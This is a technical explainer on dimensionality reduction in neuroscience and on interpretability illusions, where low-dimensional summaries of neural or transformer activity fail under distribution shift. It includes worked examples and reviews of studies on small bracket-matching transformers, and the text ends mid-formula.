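# Dimensionality reduction in neuroscience and interpretability illusions under distribution shift

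## How many units are summarised in a few dimensions, and what it means for the summary to fail

Dimensionality reduction replaces many measured variables with a few that keep most of some chosen quantity, usually variance. Neuroscientists apply it to recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons, and machine-learning researchers apply it to the internal activity of artificial neural networks. Both want to explain how a system works using a description small enough to plot or reason about. But that description comes from particular data, such as recordings of an animal performing one task or a network's activity on one kind of text. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks well supported on those data but is wrong or incomplete beyond them.

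Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) pointed out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that the two fields share the problem and many of the tools. A researcher can read every unit and connection of an artificial network on any input, but a neuroscientist sees only a sample of the brain's neurons. Humphries (2020) notes in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* that even a recording of 10,000 neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex leaves out most of the roughly half a million there.

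### Principal components and clusters

Dimensionality reduction starts with a table of activity, with one column per neuron or model unit and one row per moment or input. Each row is an activity vector, a list of N numbers that defines a point in a space with N axes. As an animal moves or a stimulus changes, the point traces a path. The path rarely covers the whole space, because many columns are redundant. For example, millions of neurons in the primary motor cortex interact to control the few muscles involved in a movement (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*).

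Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, illustrates such redundancy with a ball bouncing on a spring. Three cameras film the ball from arbitrary angles, and each records two coordinates, so the data table has six columns. Ten minutes of filming at 120 frames a second gives 72,000 rows. But the ball only moves along one line, so one well-chosen direction in the six-dimensional space captures nearly all of its motion.

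Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions. The analyst first subtracts each column's mean, which centres the cloud of points on the origin. Call the centred table X. A direction is a list of N weights, a, with length one, and Xa gives the position of every row along it. The variance of those positions is aᵀSa, where S is the covariance matrix: the variance of each column on the diagonal, the covariance of each pair of columns elsewhere. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance. Maximising aᵀSa while holding the length of a at one leads to the equation

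Sa = λa

which means that a is an eigenvector of S, a direction that S stretches without turning, and that the eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on down the list. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same answer. SVD factors the centred table into three matrices, X = ULVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components, and the squares of the numbers on the diagonal of L, divided by the number of rows minus one, are their variances.

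Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. The first component weights both neurons equally and has a variance of 9. The second weights them equally but with opposite signs and has a variance of 1. If the neurons fire 4 and 2 spikes above their averages at some moment, projecting onto the first component alone changes these values to 3 and 3. The projection keeps the rise they share but removes the difference between them, which is harmless unless a later stage of the system uses that difference.

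To project onto the first k components, the analyst keeps each row's coordinates along the first k directions and sets the rest to zero. If Vₖ holds those k directions as its columns, XVₖ is the shortened table and XVₖVₖᵀ is the same information written back into the original N columns. The k directions span a subspace, the flat set of patterns that combinations of them can produce. According to Jolliffe and Cadima, no other k-dimensional subspace comes closer to the table, as measured by the sum of squared differences.

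Researchers usually choose k by the variance explained, which is the sum of the first k eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. In the two-neuron case, the first component explains 90%. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% "a common, if subjective, cut-off point". The choice of cut-off changes how many dimensions are kept in *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex*, a study of two monkeys waiting to reach for targets. The cumulative variance explained by the first six components was 58, 82, 88, 92, 94 and 95% in one monkey, and 81, 89, 92, 94, 95 and 96% in the other. A 70% rule keeps two dimensions for the first monkey and one for the second, while a 90% rule keeps four and three. The researchers wanted to study differences between targets, so they averaged the trials for each target before the analysis, and the percentages therefore exclude variation from trial to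 trial.

Ranking directions by variance assumes that large variances mark important structure and small ones mark noise, which Shlens calls a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. Neurons that fire a lot also tend to vary a lot, so a few highly active cells can dominate the components, as Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) warn in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites work in which a small group of unrepresentative neurons skewed the summary of a population without reducing decoding accuracy, so checking decoding alone would not have revealed the problem. The components also depend on the dataset as well as the system, because a different task gives a different covariance matrix and possibly different directions.

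Clustering summarises data by replacing each row with a member of a short list. In k-means clustering, the analyst picks the number of clusters and places that many centres among the points. The algorithm assigns every row to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each centre then replaces the activity vectors assigned to it, reducing thousands of distinct vectors to, say, sixteen types. This suits an explanation in the form of rules ("in state 3, do this"), and researchers have long used clustering to extract such rules from recurrent networks. Analysts can also cluster the columns to find groups of neurons that fire together. In both cases, as Humphries notes of the simple versions, clustering always returns groups, even if the data contain none.

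### Flat dimensions and coordinates on a surface

When neural activity lies on a curved shape, its dimensions can be counted in two ways. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to fix a position on the shape, and the embedding dimensionality is the number of dimensions a flat space needs to contain it. For example, some neurons track which way a mouse's head is facing. As the mouse turns through a full circle, the activity vector of these neurons travels around a closed loop. The angle alone fixes the position on the loop, so the intrinsic dimensionality is one. The embedding dimensionality is two if the loop is flat, and three or more if it is twisted. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from the mouse thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in which the activity formed a ring whose single coordinate followed head direction. The ring was twisted, so its embedding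 dimensionality was much larger than one.

PCA counts only flat dimensions, so it gives the embedding dimensionality, which is an upper limit on the intrinsic dimensionality. Shlens gives the example of a passenger on a Ferris wheel. The wheel's angle fully determines the passenger's position, but PCA cannot recover it. Nonlinear methods look for the curved surface directly; Isomap, for example, measures distances by short steps between neighbouring points. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear methods on several recordings and often found similar results. Where the behaviour was more complex, the nonlinear methods tended to find fewer dimensions, though their results may be harder to interpret.

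Neuroscientists loosely call the surface a neural manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up. Real recordings are noisy and sparse, and *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) acknowledges that they often don't meet this definition. Experimenters record a cloud of points and infer the surface from it, so *The geometry of cognition* (2026) warns against treating a manifold and the output of a projection method as the same thing. The estimated number of dimensions also depends on choices such as the width of the time-step.

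### Activity vectors and attention in a transformer

Most of the artificial networks that matter here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives each token an activity vector, which a series of layers then updates. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, which processes each token separately. The layer adds their outputs to the vectors it received.

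Attention matches queries to keys. The model multiplies each token's vector by one learned matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how relevant j is to i. A function called softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to one. A third matrix gives each token a value vector, and token i receives the weighted average of the values. With the activity vectors as the rows of X, the whole step is

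softmax(XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ) XW_V W_O

where W_O carries the result back to the width of the activity vectors. One set of these matrices is an attention head, and a layer usually has several.

Queries and keys are activity vectors too, so an analyst can put them in a table and summarise them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, collected them from 1,000 training sequences. In one version they ran SVD on the queries and keys together and projected both onto the first k directions. In another they clustered the queries and the keys separately and replaced each vector with its nearest centre. The model then computed its attention weights from the simplified vectors. The dot product of a query and a key is a sum with one term for each direction, and the projection deletes every term after the k-th. Two keys that differ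 only along the deleted directions therefore get the same score and the same attention weight.

### A convenient tool or a theory of the circuit

Humphries distinguishes two interpretations of the finding that a neural population has few dimensions. On the weak principle, dimensionality reduction is a convenient tool that turns thousands of traces into a handful, removes fluctuations specific to single neurons, and lets the researcher ask what the population as a whole encodes. On the strong principle, the few dimensions are the signal the circuit computes with, and the many neurons are a noisy, damage-resistant way of carrying it. In the extreme version, a single neuron's tuning to leftward turns, for example, is a by-product of its part in a shared trajectory that represents "left".

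The same plot can support either principle, but the two differ in what they imply when the task changes. Under the weak principle, the components only summarise a table of recordings. If they fit poorly when the animal moves on to another task, they still describe the first table as accurately as before, and the analyst computes new components for the second. The strong principle treats the components as a description of the circuit, which is still there when the task changes. Humphries concludes that, under this principle, the low-dimensional space should persist across tasks, over time and even between brains. The strong principle could still allow for a space that changes with the task. In the leech, many of the same neurons take part in swimming and in crawling, and a circuit could hold two low-dimensional systems and switch between them. But the theory would then have to include both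 systems and the switch, and data from swimming alone would not be enough to reveal them.

A low number of dimensions cannot show which principle is right. Humphries calls it necessary but not sufficient for the strong principle, and *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) weakens it further as evidence, since networks with random connections produce similar numbers. *High-dimensional cortical signals reveal rich bimodal and working memory-like representations* points out that the success of a reduction method, linear or nonlinear, does not show that brain circuitry operates as the algorithm does. What the summary discards may also matter. Humphries mentions "soloist" neurons, whose activity is largely independent of the rest of the population, so a low-dimensional summary mostly drops them. Modelling work suggests that in visual cortex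 these are the neurons with the most consistent responses to a stimulus.

Humphries thinks the brain has both kinds of system, and that the evidence for truly low-dimensional ones is best where what they control or encode is simple, such as a crawling rhythm or a compass heading. The wider dispute is still open. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* makes nearly the same distinction between manifolds as descriptive tools and manifolds as a view of more fundamental dynamics, and calls the question contentious.

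Interpretability research on language models leans towards the strong principle, even when researchers don't put it that way. Friedman and colleagues say an explanation should help predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, including when it will fail or behave unsafely. A summary that holds only for familiar inputs is of little use for such predictions.

### Faithfulness outside the fitted data

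Suppose the model is an eight-speed bicycle, and a cyclist who commutes on it across a flat town spends 95% of the ride in fifth gear. The cyclist builds a copy that has only fifth gear. This copy is a simplified proxy, meaning the original with one internal part replaced by a summary of how that part usually behaves. Faithfulness is how closely the proxy matches the original, and the cyclist measures it by riding both and comparing times. On the commute, the in-distribution case, the times differ by one minute. In the hills, where the change of terrain is a distribution shift, they differ by fifteen minutes. The generalisation gap is the loss of faithfulness between the two settings, here fourteen minutes. (In machine learning the phrase more often means the gap between a model's own training and test error.) The commute times support the explanation that the bicycle works by turning the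 wheel at one fixed ratio to the pedals, but this is wrong because the original has eight gears.

Faithfulness means agreement with the original model, so a proxy that outperforms the original is unfaithful too. Friedman and colleagues found both worse and better proxies when they compared small transformers, some of them trained to match brackets, with simplified copies. They also distinguish two ways a proxy can come to differ from the original. PCA and clustering depend on the inputs the analyst used, and other inputs might have given different components or cluster centres. A simplification that uses no data can still agree with the model on familiar inputs and differ from it on unfamiliar ones.

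Neuroscientists can seldom run a brain on a summary of its own activity, so they usually judge whether the summary is faithful by what they can decode from it. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, Humphries and coworkers found that five to eight dimensions, about 5% of the number of recorded neurons, accounted for 80% of the variance during an escape gallop, and that further dimensions did not improve the decoding of motor output. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but Humphries points out that it covers only a few seconds of one behaviour. Research on the retina shows how much experimenters can miss by testing a narrow set of conditions. Early experimenters used bars and grids as stimuli. Later experiments with natural scenes revealed neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Friedman and colleagues note that no experiment with the simple stimuli could have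 revealed what those cells do.

### The illusion in BERT

The phrase "interpretability illusion" comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. A common way to interpret a neuron in such a model is to collect the sentences that excite it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this method to different collections of text. They found that a neuron could appear to encode a single, simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another, though it encoded something far more complex than either collection implied.

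They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activity vectors and partly to the texts, since any one dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets. The illusion also occurred for linear combinations of neurons. Each principal component is such a combination, so interpreting components instead of single units does not avoid the problem.

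*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed the advice. It drew its top examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and found that each neuron's examples came from at least two of those collections. It also chose neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than most. The paper acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its peak only in certain contexts, such as ordinary prose, and it did not examine activity below the top of each neuron's range.

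## Theory: why a summary fitted to one set of data can fail on another

Principal components can fail much as the interpretations of BERT's neurons do, when activity in the fitting data barely varies along a direction that the system uses on other data. They can also fail because the directions in which activity varies most may not be the ones that most affect the system's output. If the output is a weighted sum of the activity, a short formula describes both failures.

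### The error at the output

Let h be an activity vector, and suppose that a later part of the system turns it into a single number, y = wᵀh. The list of weights w is the readout. An analyst replaces h with Ph, where P = VₖVₖᵀ is the projection onto the first k components. The proxy's output is then wᵀPh, and it differs from the true output by

y − wᵀPh = wᵀ(I − P)h

The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, so (I − P)h is the part of the activity that the projection deletes. Squaring the difference and averaging over inputs gives

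mean squared error = wᵀ(I − P) M (I − P)w

where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ. If the activity averages zero along every direction, M is the same as the covariance matrix S. Otherwise it also includes the means, so a change in average activity alters M even when the variances stay the same.

The output error depends on which directions the projection deletes, how much activity the data contain along them, and how heavily the readout weights them. PCA uses only the activity. It picks the P that minimizes the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between h and Ph. For zero-mean data, this loss is the sum of the variances along the deleted directions. When those directions are uncorrelated, the output error is a similar sum, with each variance multiplied by the square of its readout weight. A direction with a tiny variance and a large weight therefore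 adds almost nothing to the reconstruction loss but can add a lot to the output error.

### One summary under two shifts

A hypothetical system has three independent, zero-mean directions of activity, h₁, h₂ and h₃, whose variances in the fitting data are 10, 1 and 0.01. Its readout is (1, 0, 3), so its output is y = h₁ + 3h₃.

The first two principal components are h₁ and h₂, which together keep 11/11.01, or 99.9%, of the variance. The proxy loses h₃, so its output is h₁. Its mean squared error is 3² × 0.01 = 0.09, and the true output has variance 10 + 0.09 = 10.09. R², the share of the output's variance that the proxy accounts for, is 1 − 0.09/10.09 = 0.99. From this, an analyst could reasonably conclude that the system's output is h₁.

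Shift A raises the variance of h₃ from 0.01 to 4. For example, h₃ might track turning in an animal that ran along a straight corridor in the fitting data and now runs through a maze. The squared error becomes 9 × 4 = 36 and the output variance 10 + 36 = 46, so R² falls to 0.22.

Shift B leaves h₃ as it was and lowers the variance of h₁ from 10 to 0.05. If h₁ tracked running speed, this could be the same animal standing almost still. The proxy's squared error is still 0.09, but the output variance has shrunk to 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14, so R² falls to 0.36. Most of the variation in the output now comes from h₃, which the proxy lacks. The top two-dimensional subspace hasn't changed, because h₁ and h₂ still span it even though h₂ now ranks ahead of h₁.

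| Data | Variances of h₁, h₂, h₃ | Variance kept by the original plane | Squared output error | Output variance | R² | R² after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | 10, 1, 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.09 | 10.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shift A | 10, 1, 4 | 73.3% | 36 | 46 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Shift B | 0.05, 1, 0.01 | 99.1% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The generalisation gap, measured in R², is 0.77 for shift A and 0.63 for shift B. An analyst who checked the variance explained on the new data would see a warning sign under shift A, where it drops to 73%, but not under shift B, where it stays above 99%.

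A change in average activity can increase the proxy's error as much as a change in variance. Suppose the variance of h₃ stays at 0.01 but its mean moves from 0 to 2. Its entry in M becomes 4.01 and the squared error about 36.1, while the output variance is still 10.09. R² is then −2.6, so a constant guess at the new average output would be more accurate than the proxy.

An analyst who knew the readout could do much better with fewer dimensions. Keeping only h₁ and h₃ reproduces the output exactly in every row of the table, although these directions hold only 91% of the variance in the fitting data. A single dimension is enough if it points along the readout, (1, 0, 3). Projecting onto that direction preserves the output exactly under any shift, although it holds only 9% of the variance in the fitting data. Analysts can seldom do this in practice, because neuroscientists rarely know the readout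 of a brain area, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and use the same activity for many purposes.

### Refitting as a test

The last column of the table shows the result of recomputing the components from the shifted data. Under shift A, h₁ and h₃ now have the two largest variances, so the new plane contains everything the readout uses and R² rises to 1. The new plane is more faithful on the shifted data than the original plane was on the fitting data, even though it keeps less of the variance (93% versus 99.9%). Under shift B, refitting gives the same plane and the same R².

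Refitting on the new data can therefore help find the cause of a failure. If it restores faithfulness, the original data had little or no variation along a direction that more varied data would have revealed. If it doesn't, the direction is present in the new data but too weak to rank among the top k. More data of the same kind won't help, so the analyst has to keep more dimensions or choose them by their effect on the output.

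If refitting doesn't help, though, that doesn't prove the fitting data were adequate. Suppose a shift raises the variance of h₃ to 0.5, fifty times its original value. R² falls to 0.69, and refitting doesn't improve it, because h₂ still has a larger variance than h₃ and so stays in the plane despite having no effect on the output. The fitting data were still inadequate, because h₃ barely varied in them. Refitting also requires data from the new setting, so it can explain a failure after the fact but can't rule one out in settings nobody has sampled.

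### How far a shift moves the subspace

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how far a shift can move the top subspace and on how much harm that movement does. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activity vector from a few entries in a long learned list of directions, called a dictionary. The leading directions of a dictionary span a subspace, as principal components do, and the same mathematics applies to both.

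M_fit is the second-moment matrix of the fitting data, and P_fit is the projection onto its top r directions. M_new and P_new are the same quantities for the shifted data. The subspace distance is ‖P_new − P_fit‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is zero when the subspaces coincide and can't exceed √(2r). Lim and colleagues use "faithfulness gap" to mean the distance between the dictionary's subspace and the top subspace of the new data.

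Their Proposition 1 assumes an eigengap in the fitting data, meaning that the r-th eigenvalue of M_fit exceeds the next one by some amount g_fit greater than zero. Without a gap, the top r directions are not unique. Given the gap,

‖P_new − P_fit‖ ≤ (2 / g_fit) ‖M_new − M_fit‖

When the gap is small, a small change in variance can change the subspace. If h₂ and h₃ had variances of 1.01 and 1.00, raising the variance of h₃ by 0.02 would swap their order. In the worked example the gap is 0.99. Shift A changes M by 3.99, so the proposition limits the distance to about 8.1. The actual distance is √2, or about 1.4, the largest possible between two planes in three dimensions. Shift B changes M by 9.95, more than twice as much, but doesn't move the plane at all. The proposition gives only an upper limit, so a large change in activity doesn't have to move the subspace.

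Proposition 2 is about the cost of using the wrong subspace. It assumes a gap g_new greater than zero between the r-th eigenvalue of M_new and the next one. Take any r-dimensional summary whose subspace lies at distance D from the top subspace of the new data. Its excess reconstruction loss is its loss on the new data minus the loss of P_new, the best possible choice of that size. Then

(g_new / 2) D² ≤ excess reconstruction loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_N) / 2) D²

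where λ₁ and λ_N are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new. The proof treats misalignment as an exchange. Since the summary has only r dimensions, whatever it covers outside the top r directions it must leave uncovered inside them, and the amount exchanged is D²/2. Each unit exchanged costs at least the difference between the r-th eigenvalue and the next, and at most the difference between the largest and the smallest.

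Under shift A the eigenvalues are 10, 4 and 1, so g_new is 3 and λ₁ − λ_N is 9. Since D² is 2, the excess loss must lie between 3 and 9. The original plane deletes h₃ and loses 4, while the refitted plane deletes h₂ and loses 1, so the excess is 3. This equals the lower limit because the original plane contains the third-ranked direction instead of the second.

Neither proposition includes the readout, so neither limits how large errors in behaviour can be. Under shift A, the original plane's squared output error is 36 and the refitted plane's is zero, a difference four times the upper limit on excess reconstruction loss. Under shift B, the proxy misses 64% of the output's variance, even though the subspace distance and the excess loss are both zero and the total reconstruction loss is 0.01, the same as in the fitting data.

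Reconstruction loss does limit the absolute size of output errors when the later parts of the system are not too sensitive. In the example, the squared output error cannot exceed nine times the reconstruction loss, because the deleted readout weight is 3. Lim and colleagues similarly prove that if a language model's later layers respond smoothly enough, the average change in its prediction loss is at most a constant times the average distance between the true and rebuilt activity. But the constant may be large, and even a small absolute error can be most of a small output, as in shift B.

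### A small network under a gradually increasing shift

Lim and colleagues also tested the geometry on a small network with 128 inputs, 256 hidden units and 8 outputs, in which they could vary the shift continuously. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden activity produced by uncorrelated random inputs. They then rotated and stretched the input distribution, from no change at severity 0 to the maximum at severity 1. They held the total input variance constant so that larger inputs alone wouldn't raise the error. They compared subspaces of eight dimensions, the same as the number of outputs.

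As the severity rose, the distance between the top subspaces of the original and shifted activity grew steadily, and so did the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The subspace distance had a correlation of 0.993 with the change in second moments. Lim and colleagues repeated the comparison with transcoders, related networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. They scored overlap from 0, for subspaces at right angles, to 1, for identical ones. The transcoder's overlap with the original activity's subspace stayed above 0.89 throughout, but its overlap with the shifted activity's subspace fell below 0.3 at the maximum severity. The results were much the same for dictionaries with between half and 32 times as many entries as hidden units.

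At the maximum severity, misalignment accounted for only about 31% of the loss from projecting onto eight dimensions. The other 69% would have remained even with the best eight-dimensional subspace for the shifted activity, because eight dimensions are too few to capture all the activity of 256 units.

Lim and colleagues then used activity from the shifted inputs to adapt the dictionary, rotating it onto the new top subspace and refitting the individual directions. This kept the subspace distance near zero and the reconstruction error almost constant at every severity, so the shift behaved like shift A. But these measurements cover only the hidden activity, and the experiment didn't test whether the eight outputs were preserved. As Lim and colleagues point out, the directions with the most activity need not be the ones the output weights use, so a failure like shift B could have gone unnoticed.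 In GPT-2, a small language model, rotating the dictionary until the distance was zero lowered one of their measures of causal faithfulness.

### How a simple task limits the measured dimensionality

Shift A requires fitting data in which an important direction hardly varies. Neuroscience experiments may routinely produce such data, because experimenters control behaviour tightly and repeat a few conditions many times. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, proposed this as a likely reason so many recordings look low-dimensional. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, gave the full theory and tested it on monkeys.

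They measure dimensionality with the participation ratio, which needs no cut-off for variance explained:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. D is 1 if one direction holds all the variance, and N if N directions share it equally. For many typical recordings, D is about the number of components needed to explain 80 to 90% of the variance. In the worked example, D is 11.01² / (10² + 1² + 0.01²) = 1.2.

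The limit exists because neural activity changes smoothly. Suppose a monkey makes one reach lasting a time T, and its neural activity takes a time τ to change appreciably. The path of activity can turn in a new direction only about once every τ, so the number of dimensions it can explore is proportional to T/τ. The same reasoning applies if the monkey reaches at different angles. The angles span 2π radians, and the activity changes appreciably only over some width Δ, roughly the width of a neuron's tuning to direction, so the corresponding ratio is 2π/Δ. The maximum number of dimensions is proportional to the product of the two ratios.

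Gao and colleagues call this maximum the neural task complexity, or NTC. For a task with K parameters, where parameter k covers a range Lₖ and the activity changes appreciably over a length ℓₖ,

NTC = (2/π)^(K/2) × (L₁/ℓ₁) × (L₂/ℓ₂) × … × (L_K/ℓ_K)

They prove that D can't exceed either the NTC or the number of recorded neurons. The covariance between neurons and the covariance between moments of the task have the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, so D depends only on how similar the activity patterns are at different moments. Removing long-range similarities and evening out the rest can only raise D, and the resulting upper bound depends only on the ranges and the smoothness.

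The test used recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching in eight directions. In the first monkey, the average reach lasted 600 milliseconds, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians, so the NTC was (2/π) × (600/126) × (2π/1.82) = 10.5. The participation ratio was 7.1, from 109 recorded neurons. In the second monkey, the NTC was 8.6 and the participation ratio was 4.6, from 42 neurons. The theory implies that recording all roughly 500 million neurons in macaque motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above 10.5 in the first monkey or 8.6 in the second. As a partial check, Gao and colleagues discarded up to two thirds of the recorded neurons and found nearly the same dimensionality. When they analysed shorter segments of the reaches, which lowers the NTC, the dimensionality also fell.

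A low dimensionality therefore means different things depending on which limit it is near:

- If it is close to the number of recorded neurons and far below the NTC, the experimenter may need to record more neurons.
- If it is close to the NTC and far below the number of neurons, the task and the smoothness of the activity are enough to explain it.
- If it is far below both, something about the circuit itself must be restricting the activity. Gao and colleagues construct such a circuit, in which the connections amplify a few patterns and damp the rest.

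Only the last case is evidence for Humphries's strong principle, that the circuit computes with the few dimensions. Gao and colleagues place both monkeys in the middle case and conclude that motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of the activity allow. This conclusion is less well supported for the second monkey, whose activity reached only 53% of its limit, compared with 68% for the first. They also show that a random smooth surface with no other structure reaches the full NTC, so we can infer little about how the circuit computes from activity close to the limit.

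The theory predicts that a richer task will uncover more dimensions. Assuming that neural activity would be as smooth as in the flat task, Gao and colleagues estimated an NTC of about 25 for a monkey reaching to points all over a sphere. A summary with seven to ten dimensions, adequate for the flat task, could miss more than half of what the same neurons do in the spherical one. *How the brain might work* (2017) concludes more broadly, from the early version of the theory, that low-dimensional signals in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks.

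The prediction depends on several assumptions. The theory covers activity averaged over repeated trials, so it leaves out changes in attention and anything else the task doesn't control. Its estimate of smoothness comes from the recordings, and a new task might change that smoothness. It also assumes that unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, which could be false if an area contains several cell types or if neighbouring patches have different functions.

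Gao and colleagues are more optimistic about recording only a small sample of neurons. If activity is spread widely over the population, the number of neurons needed to recover its shape grows only with the logarithm of the NTC. This supports summarizing activity in one task from a hundred or so neurons. The summary can still fail on a different task, because even a perfect recording of every neuron during straight reaches would miss the directions in which activity varies only during other movements.

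The limit also does not apply to directions with little variance. The participation ratio gives them almost no weight, so it can be 1.2, as in the worked example, when the output depends on both h₁ and h₃. Under shift B the ratio is 1.1, and h₂, the direction that dominates it, has no effect on the output.

### Two or three dimensions in networks trained on simple tasks

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether simple tasks lead to low-dimensional activity when nothing in the design forces it. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They trained ten networks per task, each with 256 recurrent units and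 on only that task, and recorded 200 trials from each network.

They estimated the intrinsic dimensionality of each network's activity from small neighbourhoods of the data. In each neighbourhood, they fitted the distances between points to the pattern expected for each number of dimensions. They discarded neighbourhoods that were too curved and took the most common estimate as the result. For most tasks it was between two and three, but it rose to as much as four in decision tasks with a delay, where the network had to remember the first stimulus while waiting for the second.

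In one of the simplest tasks, the network had to respond immediately in the direction of a stimulus. Its activity formed a cone. The tip was the silent state before the stimulus, position along the cone corresponded to time within the trial, and position around it corresponded to the angle of the response. Two coordinates are enough to describe such a surface, and the estimated intrinsic dimension was 2.35. But the cone curved through many linear dimensions. Parallel analysis, which keeps the principal components that explain more variance than those of shuffled data, gave a dimension of seven.

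The flat counts also varied between networks trained on the same task. For some of the direction tasks, parallel analysis gave 6 to 11 dimensions, while the intrinsic estimates were nearly constant. Fadanni and colleagues suggest that the intrinsic dimensionality reflects what the task requires, while the flat directions depend more on the particular training run. They also note that the NTC limits the participation ratio, a flat measure, and is generally much larger than the intrinsic dimensionality.

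These results support the link between simple tasks and low dimensionality, but only for networks performing the task they had learned. They also show that variance can be a poor guide to the output. In the immediate-response task, the first principal component held 64% of the variance and mostly tracked time within the trial. The response angle, which the network must get right, lay mainly in the smaller components. In some networks trained on tasks of this kind, the participation ratio was close to one, even though a single dimension dominated by time could not specify the response.

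## Small transformers compared with their simplified copies

Fadanni and colleagues measured their recurrent networks only on the tasks the networks had learned, so we can't infer from their results how accurate a low-dimensional summary would be on anything new. Friedman and colleagues tested this in transformers by training small models, building simplified copies of them, and checking whether each copy still behaved like the original on unfamiliar inputs. Their paper, published in 2024 at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the founding result on this kind of illusion and still the most direct test of it, because they controlled the training data, the shift and the summary.

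### A language made of brackets

Most of the experiments use a Dyck language, a set of strings in which every opening bracket has a partner and the pairs nest properly. The string `({})` belongs to the language, but `({)}` does not. The language has 20 bracket types, and the training sentences reach a depth of at most 10, where depth is the number of brackets open at once. Human syntax and computer code nest in the same way, but in a Dyck language the correct answer is always known.

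The model reads a sentence one bracket at a time and predicts the next. The earlier brackets don't determine whether a new bracket will open, or of what type, but the only legal closing bracket is the one that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues therefore scored only closing brackets, and only those at least ten positions after their opening brackets, so that nearby tokens would not be enough to predict them. Guessing at random among the closing brackets would give 5% accuracy.

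They used four test sets, which depart from the training sentences to different degrees. The structure of a sentence is its sequence of opening (O) and closing (C) brackets, ignoring their types. In the examples below, the training set contains `({})()`, whose structure is OOCCOC, but no sentence with the structure OOCOCC.

| Test set | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | The choice of bracket types | `{()}{}`, which is also OOCCOC |
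| Unseen structure, up to 32 brackets | The structure | `({}{})`, which is OOCOCC |
| Unseen structure, more than 32 brackets | The structure, in a longer sentence | Seventeen pairs in an order absent from training |
| Unseen depth | The amount of nesting | Eleven opening brackets in a row, then their partners |

The sentences are split by length because structure and length are hard to separate. Five pairs of brackets can form only 42 structures, so short structures recur often among 200,000 training sentences. Sixteen pairs can form more than 35 million if nesting depth is unlimited. Sentences whose structure appeared in training are therefore mostly short, and a copy might do worse on unseen structures only because they are longer.

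For the unseen-depth set, Friedman and colleagues sampled sentences from a version of the language with a maximum depth of 20 and kept those that reached a depth of at least 10. These sentences still begin and end at shallow depths, so an average score on this set covers both depths seen in training and new ones.

### Compute the depth, then match it

The main model has two layers, each with one attention head and a small feedforward network, and its activity vectors have 32 entries. Researchers had already worked out by hand how a transformer this small could match brackets. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, a 2023 companion workshop paper by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, describes the method. The first attention layer computes the depth at each position, the first feedforward network turns each depth into a distinct direction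 of activity, and the second attention layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

In the unfinished sentence `{}({}`, if the first head spreads its attention evenly over the five brackets and the value is +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer, the average is 1/5. Multiplying by the position, 5, gives a depth of 1. The depths after each bracket are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1. The first `{` and the `(` are both openers with a depth of 1, and the `(` is more recent, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

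How many dimensions the second step needs depends on how the model encodes depth. With a separate direction for every depth, a language of depth 10 needs about ten. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, describe an encoding by Yao and colleagues (2021) that needs only two. It turns depth d into a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with

θ = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

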